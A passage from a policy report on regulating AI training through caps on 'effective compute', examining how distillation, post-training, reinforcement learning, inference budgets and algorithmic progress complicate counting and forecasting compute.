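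The joint analysis gives the example of phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its large share of synthetic training text. Generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, so leaving out this compute would have changed the count by less than the EU's permitted error. The writers consider phi-4 a relatively extreme case. In distillation, leaving out the compute used to train the teacher model can change the count much more. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, was trained with about 3% of its teacher's training compute and kept 97% of the teacher's performance.

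A regulator still has good practical reasons not to count the teacher's training. Meta distilled both of the smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth. If each student's total included all of Behemoth's training compute, the regulator would count the same operations twice. If the students split that compute, each one's total would depend on how many more students Meta trained later. Sometimes the developer doesn't know the teacher's training compute. For example, phi-4's teacher was GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published that model's size or training compute.

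If a cap does not account for the teacher, however, developers could build a chain of models, each under the cap and each learning from the one before. Kim and colleagues tested one step of such a chain by training a student on a mix of real text and text from a teacher of the same size. The student reached a lower loss than the teacher. They tested only that one step, with models of 300 million parameters, so it is unclear how far such a chain could go.

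A loss measure avoids the question of attribution, because an inspector only has to test the student. It works well when the student imitates the teacher during pre-training and the test text is ordinary writing or code, but it misses most of the gain when the student learns from a teacher's worked reasoning in post-training. Benchmarks capture gains from both kinds of distillation, but they may overstate the abilities of distilled models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

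### Post-training

To compare improvements as different as a better prompt and access to a calculator, Davidson and colleagues converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, the efficiency multiplier for a single technique. They took a model trained with compute C, measured its performance with the technique, and estimated the compute C′ that would give the same performance without it. The gain is C′/C.

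Most of these estimates are lower bounds because they come from published results, not new experiments. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those benchmarks, the fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

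| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Inference cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10x |
| Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | about 200x |
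| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | more than 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80x |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human examples and preferences | more than 3,900 at following instructions | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5x. A raw compute count would capture almost none of this, because fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. A loss measure would also miss nearly all of it. One exception is memory retrieval, in which the model looks up similar passages while it predicts a text. Its gain was more than 43x on one next-word prediction dataset, and a loss measure would detect this if the inspector left retrieval switched on.

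On tasks other than following instructions, InstructGPT's gain was over 130 for some language benchmarks, but there was no gain for many others. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any individual estimate and did not know how the gains would combine or how they would change with model size.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because developers routinely train current models to reason and use tools. A current reasoning model probably gains little from being told to think step by step. The same improvements now come from reinforcement learning, which uses more compute.

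An early example is the step from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, scores rose from 48% to 77% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. They estimate that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. These estimates are informed guesses, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 builds on GPT-4o or published the compute for either model.

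With the slope of 5 and the average k from the earlier benchmark examples, the jump on GPQA Diamond is equivalent to about 5x the effective compute and the jump on MATH to about 33x. The real slopes of the two benchmarks may be quite different, but the raw count rises by at most 1.1x in either case. Some of the gain also comes from inference, because o1 reasons at length.

The EU rule for modified models would not cover a change of this size. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would also have stayed below that limit. Reinforcement learning that took about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%.

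### The growing cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that developers could increase it many times over without adding much to their total training compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that ratio.

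He worked out from OpenAI's published charts that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as letting the model reason for three times as many tokens. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes total training compute, with pre-training set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Increase in total |
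|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8x |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5x |

If Ord is right, each row brings roughly the same improvement. A cap on raw compute would hardly have affected the first step but would probably block the third. Raw compute counts may therefore reflect future gains from reinforcement learning better than early ones, although a developer could still make room for more reinforcement learning under a cap by doing less pre-training.

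The table also shows why a regulator can't fix the problem by giving post-training FLOP a higher weight. The first step adds 0.09 units of compute and the second adds 0.9, but both bring the same benefit. A weight that suited the first would be ten times too high for the second.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord's estimate rests on slopes read from a few data points, and that it would take his figures "with a grain of salt". It also expects developers to have become more efficient since o1 and o3, mainly through better and more varied training tasks. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of the older GRPO, the kind of improvement a raw compute count would miss.

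The ScaleRL comparison comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which also fits a curve to the share of problems a model solves as reinforcement learning continues. The researchers measured this share every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than the power law that researchers use for pre-training:

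R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the curve's steepness.

The ceiling is a problem for effective compute because the measure rises steeply just below it and is undefined above it. Suppose a reference recipe starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 70%, and is halfway between them at 10²⁴ FLOP, with B equal to 1. A new model that solves 65% of the problems has 9 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP, and one that solves 69% has 4.9 × 10²⁵. A model that solves 71% has no defined effective compute, because the reference recipe could not reach that score with any amount of compute.

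Researchers also can't extend these curves very far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both fit the data very closely. Their forecasts of further training were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. A regulator who wants to know what the reference recipe would have achieved with ten times the reinforcement learning would probably have to do that training.

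Even raw compute is harder to count in this stage. One method in the EU guidelines multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. That share is lower in reinforcement learning because much of the time goes to generating the model's attempts. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% of peak speed for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a month of reinforcement learning uses half as many FLOP as a month of pre-training on the same chips, so a regulator who applied the pre-training figure to both would overestimate reinforcement learning compute by a factor of two.

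### Inference

A reasoning model has no single effective compute value unless the test fixes how much compute the model may use on each question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base model. He separated the gain at equal answer length from the gain from longer reasoning.

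| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points |
| Practice version of AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had previously estimated a roughly even split. Ord attributes a larger share to longer reasoning because he accounted for the newer model writing about twice as much even with its reasoning mode off. His results cover one pair of models. On either estimate, though, a test that allowed only short answers would miss much of what the model can do.

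Ord also finds that 100 times as much inference compute commonly raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80% on tests that need a lot of reasoning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and tests it on such a benchmark. The reference recipe, which answers without long reasoning, would have scored 20% with the same training compute. The table uses a slope of 5 and the average k again.

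| Tokens allowed per question | Score | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 25,000 | 63% | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 80% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

Under a cap of 10²⁶ effective FLOP, the model complies at the low budget and is far over the limit at the high one. The 27x difference is plausible given two older estimates, cited by Ord, that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about 100 times as much training. At that rate, 100 times as much inference would be worth about 22 times as much training.

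A rule could give every model the same inference budget. FLOP per question would be a fairer unit than tokens, because a large model uses more FLOP per token than a small one. A fixed budget captures improvements in how well models use their reasoning. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million.

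If the budget is low, though, the test misses what the model can do for a user who spends more. A high budget makes testing expensive, but it also reveals capabilities before they become cheap to use. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

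The regulator could instead require a curve of scores at several budgets, which would show whether performance is still rising at the largest budget tested. In the example, if the same trend continued to a million tokens, the model would reach about 94% and its effective compute would be about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Many models level off earlier, so the regulator shouldn't assume the trend continues without testing it. It would also have to decide which point on the curve must comply with the cap, and the highest point is the strictest choice.

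A separate limit on use would restrict how much compute anyone may use to run the model, leaving the training cap unchanged. This is the only option that would limit the AI research assistants behind much of the acceleration METR described. But the regulator would have to monitor data centres long after training ended, and it could do little about a model that anyone can download.

The limit would also have to cover use inside the company. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of more inference depend heavily on whether developers use it to serve customers or to train models. Suppose a developer lets its model use 100,000 tokens on each problem, keeps the correct answers, and trains the next model to find them in 1,000. The next model then matches the old model's 100,000-token score with only 1,000 tokens per problem. Under the EU rule, the inference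 used to produce the answers would count towards the next model's training compute, as long as the developer kept the answers private.

For a cap, the safest choice is probably a fixed inference budget close to the most compute the developer itself could use on an important problem, with the curve reported alongside it. Developers have the chips to run their own models at high budgets, regardless of what their customers pay for.

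### What each measure registers

| Source of capability | Raw training compute | Prediction loss | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data selection | No | Yes, if the test text resembles the selected data | Yes, in the subjects tested |
| More compute spent on scarce text | The cost, in full | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation | The student's run; the teacher's training usually not | Yes in pre-training, mostly not in post-training | Yes, perhaps too strongly |
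| Synthetic data | Generation only if the rule includes it | Partly, depending on the test text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The cost, which was small at first | No | Yes |
| Prompting and tools | Almost nothing | Rarely | Yes, if the test includes them |
| Longer reasoning at inference | No | No | Yes, up to the test's budget |

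## How stable the conversion from raw to effective compute is

A cap on effective compute would be easiest to run if a regulator could measure a training method's efficiency multiplier once and apply it to every later model. That works only if the multiplier stays the same for small and large training runs and the reference recipe remains a usable standard as methods change. Small refinements to an existing architecture seem to come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but large changes of method don't.

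### Why the multiplier changes with scale

The multiplier compares two scaling curves. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to reach any given loss, the multiplier is always 10, and the two curves are parallel on logarithmic axes. If the new method's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with compute, so no single multiplier describes it.

The best-studied case is the replacement of the LSTM (long short-term memory), a common architecture for language models before 2017, by the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, so it tends to lose details from much earlier. A transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers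 with the same number of parameters, but fell behind on later tokens. Larger models also improved faster as the passage went on. A bigger transformer therefore benefits from long passages in a way that a bigger LSTM mostly can't. The paper matched models by parameters rather than compute, so its comparison suggests why the architectures' scaling curves separate but not how quickly.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each family to measure the separation in compute. The exponent a, in the earlier notation, was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above the floor.

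Setting the two curves equal shows how the multiplier depends on the new model's raw compute C:

multiplier ∝ C^(a_new / a_ref − 1)

With these exponents the power is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute raises its multiplier by about 2.4x.

Suppose a new method has the same relation to the reference recipe, and a regulator measures a multiplier of 10 in a test run of 10²² FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁶ effective FLOP, the regulator would allow a run of 10²⁵ raw FLOP. But at that size the multiplier would be about 146, so the model's effective compute would be about 15 times the cap. The correct allowance would be about 1.4 × 10²⁴ raw FLOP.

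A multiplier can also grow without any change of architecture. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with more compute spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more text. Later research at DeepMind, known as Chinchilla, found that the two should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute a developer saves by switching from the old rule to the new one. It gives about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 7x at 10²³ and 46x at 10²⁵. If a regulator had frozen a reference recipe in 2020 with the old rule in it, developers' multipliers would have kept rising as they built larger models, even if nobody had invented anything after Chinchilla. (The formula assumes that developers really followed the old rule, and it is unclear how many did.)

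The choice of reference can even determine whether there is any progress to measure. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. They assume that this design always halves the compute an ordinary transformer would need. The multiplier therefore stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer, but grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM.

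### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The results for minor improvements are more encouraging for a regulator, because the multiplier changes less with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four refinements introduced since 2017. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. That difference would raise the multiplier by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute.

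Most of the evidence for growing multipliers comes from extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training became 3,360x as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributing 352x. They get these figures by extending curves from tiny models to runs of about 10²² FLOP. If the gap between the two architectures' scaling exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485x to about 36,000x. They also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

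*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and others, gives the transformer a much smaller role. It fitted a statistical model to 103 transformers and 127 other language models, and attributed about a 7x gain to the transformer. That is 20% of all progress over nine years on a logarithmic scale, compared with 72% in the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. The curves in the small experiments separate, but nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to show whether they keep separating at the scale of a frontier model.

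In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to separate techniques that help at any model size from those that help mainly at large sizes. They trained two sizes of a scaled-down GPT-2, changed one technique at a time, and measured how many training steps each version needed to match the baseline.

| Change to the baseline model | Expected to help | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
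|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | At any size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of the tokens) | At any size | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with a faster implementation of attention | At any size | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (needs less memory) | At large sizes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at only some earlier tokens) | At large sizes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

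The last two techniques made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one's efficiency roughly unchanged, which fits the classification. However, the combined gain from the techniques that should help at any size fell by almost half from the smaller model to the larger one. A regulator who measured that gain in the smaller model would have overestimated it for the larger one.

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run at 50,000 steps, whereas the full-size model normally trains for about 600,000. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a multiplier of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

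*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, gives examples of researchers disagreeing about the effect of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x gain. Forethought cites one estimate of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another of 20x at 10²⁰, and in both cases the gain keeps growing with compute. It also cites a paper in which data filtering helped at small amounts of compute but did harm at large ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that a multiplier from a small test is always too low or always too high. It would need tests at several sizes, with the largest fairly close to the runs it wants to limit.

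Even at a single size, a regulator can't safely multiply the gains from separate techniques. When Gundlach and colleagues removed their four refinements one by one, the product of the separate gains was 3.55x. When they removed all four together, the gain estimated from fitted curves was only 1.33x. Comparing individual training runs instead gave 2.7x, so the measurement is uncertain by about a factor of two. A regulator should therefore compare whole recipes.

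### Published yearly rates

A regulator could assume that efficiency improves by a fixed factor each year, rather than measure it for every model. The many published estimates of this factor measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate covers only pre-training. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated about 6x a year using their capability index, which reflects part of the gain from post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) included post-training and estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

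Two more recent estimates are again far apart. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that combined public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The models were trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data increased effective compute 12x over the whole period, and newer recipes increased it 3.7x. Together they increased it 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. This is well below the 44x expected from multiplying the two gains, so the problem with adding up gains from separate techniques seems to apply to data as well.

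Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the highest of the broad estimates. Its best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It also says that this guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57x (1.49x to 1.65x) | Public recipes and data, at no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP |
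| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Pre-training from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated along the growth in compute |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | Compute needed for a given loss, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x (1x to 50x) | Frontier models' scores on a capability index |
| Epoch AI | 10x (2x to 50x) | A judgement about all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Compute needed to catch up with an existing level of capability |

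The narrow interval in the first row covers only the noise in that one experiment. Dwarkesh Podcast gives several reasons why 1.57x is too low for frontier models, including the experiment's small scale and its lack of new data sources, synthetic data and tokenizer improvements. The data gains could also shrink with scale, because a large model has more capacity to spare for poor text than a small one does.

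A different weakness of the 3x estimate is that its statistical model assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's post, whose author also worked on the original estimate, calls this assumption clearly false. It also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Two of these estimates can agree without confirming each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of about 3x to 4x a year and argues that they describe different processes. One of them concerns the cost of running models rather than training compute.

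### Catching up and advancing the frontier

An estimate of catch-up progress measures how little compute a later model needs to match a capability level that an earlier model reached. An estimate of frontier progress measures how much the leading developers' methods have improved at the scale of their largest runs. The two would give the same rate if all scaling curves were parallel and everyone used the same methods, but developers who are catching up have several advantages.

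Distillation is the most important reason that followers reach a given level with less counted training compute than the first developer. A follower can learn from a stronger model, whose training compute usually doesn't appear in the follower's total, while the first developer to reach a new level has no such model. Followers also know that the level is attainable and roughly how the leader reached it. They can choose their training data to suit the tests that define the level, so some of the measured progress is narrower than it looks.

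Part of the difference comes from the method. MIRI drew a line through the most compute-efficient models at each date, so its estimate reflects the best case rather than the typical developer. Such lines often rest on only a few models. Epoch AI notes that this approach has occasionally produced absurd estimates, such as 30,000x a year.

The appropriate rate for a cap depends on how far the cap is below the current frontier. If it is far below, developers under the cap can learn from stronger models that already exist, so a catch-up rate applies better. If the cap is at the frontier and everyone obeys it, developers soon run out of stronger models to learn from, and progress should be closer to the frontier rate. A low cap therefore weakens faster than a high one, unless the regulator also restricts distillation from models above the cap.

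All the historical rates for frontier models come from a period when the compute used for notable models grew about 4x a year. A cap would slow or stop that growth. If much of the past gain came from methods that work better at larger scale, efficiency would improve more slowly under a fixed cap. Using an earlier version of the figures by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (about 3.3x a year) while compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months (about 1.9x a year) at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP.

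Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would be more effective than earlier analyses assumed. It applies this conclusion to a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal cites a 3x yearly gain and calls for a ban on research into better algorithms, but Forethought thinks that slower progress at constant compute weakens the case for the ban. By the same reasoning, a cap that lets compute keep growing would make it harder to keep algorithmic progress slow, because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to notice.

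Sanderson and colleagues are less optimistic about limits on hardware. They think techniques that help at any size would still produce progress if compute were frozen. Both views can be right, since progress at a fixed scale could slow without stopping. The disagreement is about how much progress would remain. The estimate of 1.9x a year does little to settle this, because it refers to models far smaller than any a cap would target, and most of the gain comes from one invention, the transformer.

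Epoch AI notes that capabilities have continued to improve over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence doesn't explain well. Better data probably explains it better, and a cap on compute wouldn't necessarily slow improvements in data.

### The scheduled discount

A scheduled discount lowers a raw-compute cap each year by an assumed rate of efficiency gain. If the cap starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and the assumed gain is 3x a year, the cap falls to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three.

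The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to test a model. The regulator needs no reference recipe or secret test text, and a developer can't lower its measured efficiency by making a model perform badly. Every developer also knows years in advance how large a run it may plan, and doesn't have to reveal how efficient its methods are.

The disadvantage is that any error in the assumed rate compounds. After t years, the effective compute that the rule allows differs from the intended amount by a factor of (true rate / assumed rate)^t. The table shows this for an assumed rate of 3x per year.

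| True yearly gain | Allowed effective compute after one year, relative to the intended limit | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 0.52x | 0.14x |
| 3x | 1x | 1x |
| 6x | 2x | 8x |
| 10x | 3.3x | 37x |
| 16x | 5.3x | 152x |
| 60x | 20x | 8,000x |

If the true rate is 6x instead of the assumed 3x, the cap is 8 times too loose after three years. If the regulator assumes 6x to be safe and the true rate is 3x, the cap is 8 times too strict, with a ceiling of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The published estimates don't narrow the rate down enough to avoid such errors. Epoch AI's interval runs from 2x to 50x, and after three years the results at those two rates differ by a factor of more than 15,000.

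The 60x row is an extreme case for a cap that starts at the frontier, because it assumes catch-up progress continues at the same rate even with fewer stronger models to learn from. It is more relevant to a cap that starts well below existing models.

If the efficiency multiplier grows with scale, lowering the ceiling on raw compute also lowers the multiplier. Suppose methods have become 27 times as efficient at the original ceiling, and the multiplier changes with scale as much as it does between transformers and LSTMs. Cutting raw compute 27-fold would then reduce effective compute too far, and a cut of about 11-fold would be enough. The 27-fold cut would be correct if the multiplier were the same at every scale.

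A schedule also treats all developers alike, though their efficiency could differ widely. Magic claims to have matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code with about a sixtieth of the compute. Under a common raw ceiling, the most efficient developer gets the most effective compute, and any company that improves faster than the assumed rate keeps the benefit. This gives developers a strong reason to pursue the efficiency gains that the discount is supposed to cancel.

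Heim and Koessler give reasons why a regulator might want to raise a threshold over time. Experience may show that models just above it pose little risk. As training becomes cheaper and more efficient, a fixed threshold also covers more and more small developers, which adds to their burden and to the cost of oversight. They were writing about thresholds for scrutiny, but a falling cap would cover even more small developers. After three years at 3x a year, the cap of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model from the opening example, which was well below the original cap. An automatic schedule would keep lowering the cap even if defences had improved enough to make such models acceptable.

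A regulator could limit the damage by setting the discount one year at a time and correcting earlier mistakes each time. If it assumed 3x when the true figure was 6x, the cap would then be about 2 times too loose instead of 8. But the regulator would need to measure progress industry-wide, including training compute figures for recent closed models, which developers rarely publish. It would also lose some of the predictability that makes a fixed schedule attractive, though a fixed schedule would leave an acceleration like the one METR reported at Anthropic uncorrected for years.

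### When the reference recipe can't match a new model

Effective compute may have no finite value after a change of method, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example, where the recipe's success rate had a ceiling. A recipe's loss can also level off above the lowest loss possible on the text, because of limits such as a fixed dataset or an architecture that can't use long passages. If a new model's loss is lower than the recipe can reach, the formula has no solution.

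Gundlach and colleagues mention this case in an appendix, where they say informally that the older method would need "infinite" compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a milder form of the problem in image recognition. An easy performance target makes algorithmic progress look small, because old models can reach it with moderately more compute. With a hard target, old models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute, so almost all of the improvement seems to come from better algorithms.

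The conversion factor can stop being useful long before it becomes infinite. If the fitted curves continued unchanged, an LSTM would need around 10³¹ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and no experiment could check that figure.

A model's effective compute is undefined if it performs better than the reference recipe could with any amount of compute, but a level cap can still be applied to it. Any finite cap corresponds to a performance that the recipe could reach with enough compute, so such a model is above the cap. If the regulator wants to allow such models, for example under a growth cap whose ceiling rises each year, it cannot express the new limit in the old unit.

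**Re-basing** means replacing the reference recipe with a newer one, and the regulator must convert the cap when this happens. If the new recipe is 6x as efficient and the cap stays at 10²⁶ effective FLOP, every model's effective compute falls to a sixth and the cap becomes 6 times looser. The safest conversion is to find the performance the old recipe would reach at the cap, then set the new cap at the compute the new recipe needs to match it. This keeps a level cap exactly as strict as before.

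Changing the reference model doesn't preserve growth rates. If the old reference were an LSTM and the new one a transformer, an allowance that doubled each year in the old unit would grow about 1.65x a year in the new one. A regulator that kept the doubling in the new unit would let capability rise faster than before. Historical figures in the old unit would also need recalculating, and a single conversion factor wouldn't be enough.

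**Chaining** keeps one continuous series by multiplying a sequence of shorter comparisons. Statistical offices do something similar with price indices. Many goods from decades ago are no longer sold, so the offices compare each basket of goods with the next and multiply the changes. If recipe B is 5x as efficient as A, and C is 4x as efficient as B, then the chained estimate is that C is 20x as efficient as A, even if A could never produce a model as good as C's best.

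Each link compares two recipes at a level both can reach, so the regulator avoids long extrapolations. But the result depends on the level it chooses. In the experiment with LSTMs and transformers, the link would be 7.9x at the higher loss and 29x at the lower one, so the choice would change every later figure by a factor of 3.7. Errors in the links also accumulate, as they do when a regulator renews a benchmark suite. Chained effective compute is also no longer the compute that the original recipe would have needed.

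A plain capability limit, stated as a loss or an index value, removes the reference recipe from the rule. The regulator can set it at the performance the old recipe would have reached at the cap, and it stays the same when that recipe becomes obsolete. Continuity with the compute cap is lost if the regulator later changes the limit, because a 0.05 change in loss or a 5-point change in the index has no fixed equivalent in compute. The test must also remain useful when training methods change. A loss limit would be of little use for a system that solved problems well but wasn't trained to predict text.

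The regulator could combine a capability limit with re-basing, and use a recent reference recipe only to plan runs and choose the size of the next step. An error in the recipe would then affect planning but not the legal limit. Chaining would be more useful for statistics on long-term progress, where a factor of two matters less than it does to a developer that needs permission to train.

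## Applying the cap to a training run

A developer can budget raw compute before training begins, but it learns a model's effective compute only from a forecast or from tests on the model itself. A cap would therefore have to start with a forecast and correct it as the run goes on. The procedure could work like this:

1. The developer trains several small models with its new recipe, measures their loss on the official test text, and extrapolates to the size it wants.
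2. The regulator turns this forecast into an allowance of raw FLOP, minus a safety margin.
3. During the run, an inspector tests saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints.
4. The developer stops pre-training when the model reaches the limit.
5. The inspector tests the model again after post-training, this time on benchmarks.

In the earlier invented example, the cap is 10²⁶ effective FLOP, which corresponds to a minimum loss of 0.856 if E is 0.500. The developer's recipe has an efficiency multiplier of 10, so the model should reach the limit at about 10²⁵ raw FLOP.

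### Forecasting the loss

Developers already forecast loss in their own research. Anthropic answered OpenAI's proposal on 4 December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for loss's drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

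In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested how far such forecasts can extrapolate. They fitted a scaling law to five small models, the largest with 411 million parameters, and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. Training that model took about 300 times as much compute as training the five small models combined.

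The large model was also heavily overtrained, with about 640 tokens per parameter, while four of the five small models had 20. This makes the result more useful for a cap, because developers often overtrain their models. Gadre and colleagues found that changing the ratio of tokens to parameters moves the scaling curve up or down but hardly changes its exponent. But their largest runs were more than a thousand times smaller than the one in the example.

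A developer would need small runs at several sizes, because some methods help more in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for an architecture that is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that tested it only at 10²⁰ FLOP would underestimate the effective compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by a factor of 3.6.

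Even a good forecast has some error, and the conversion to effective compute magnifies it. The table shows what happens in the example if the finished model's loss is lower than forecast, with the multiplier held at 10 and a at 0.05.

| Final loss below forecast by | Effective compute relative to forecast | Raw FLOP that would still comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05x | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.5% | 1.3x | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
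| 1% | 1.6x | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2% | 2.7x | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

If a developer's forecasts are usually accurate to within 1%, the regulator might grant about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at first and release more if the checkpoints match the forecast. A developer can resume training if it stops too early, but if it overshoots, it has already built a model above the cap.

### Forecasting benchmark results

Gadre and colleagues also tried to forecast benchmark results. They found that the average error on a set of tasks falls in a regular way as loss falls:

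Err(L) = u − v · e^(−wL)

Here L is the loss, and u, v and w are constants that they fitted to small models. To forecast a large model's results, they predicted its loss and then put that loss into the formula. This predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point.

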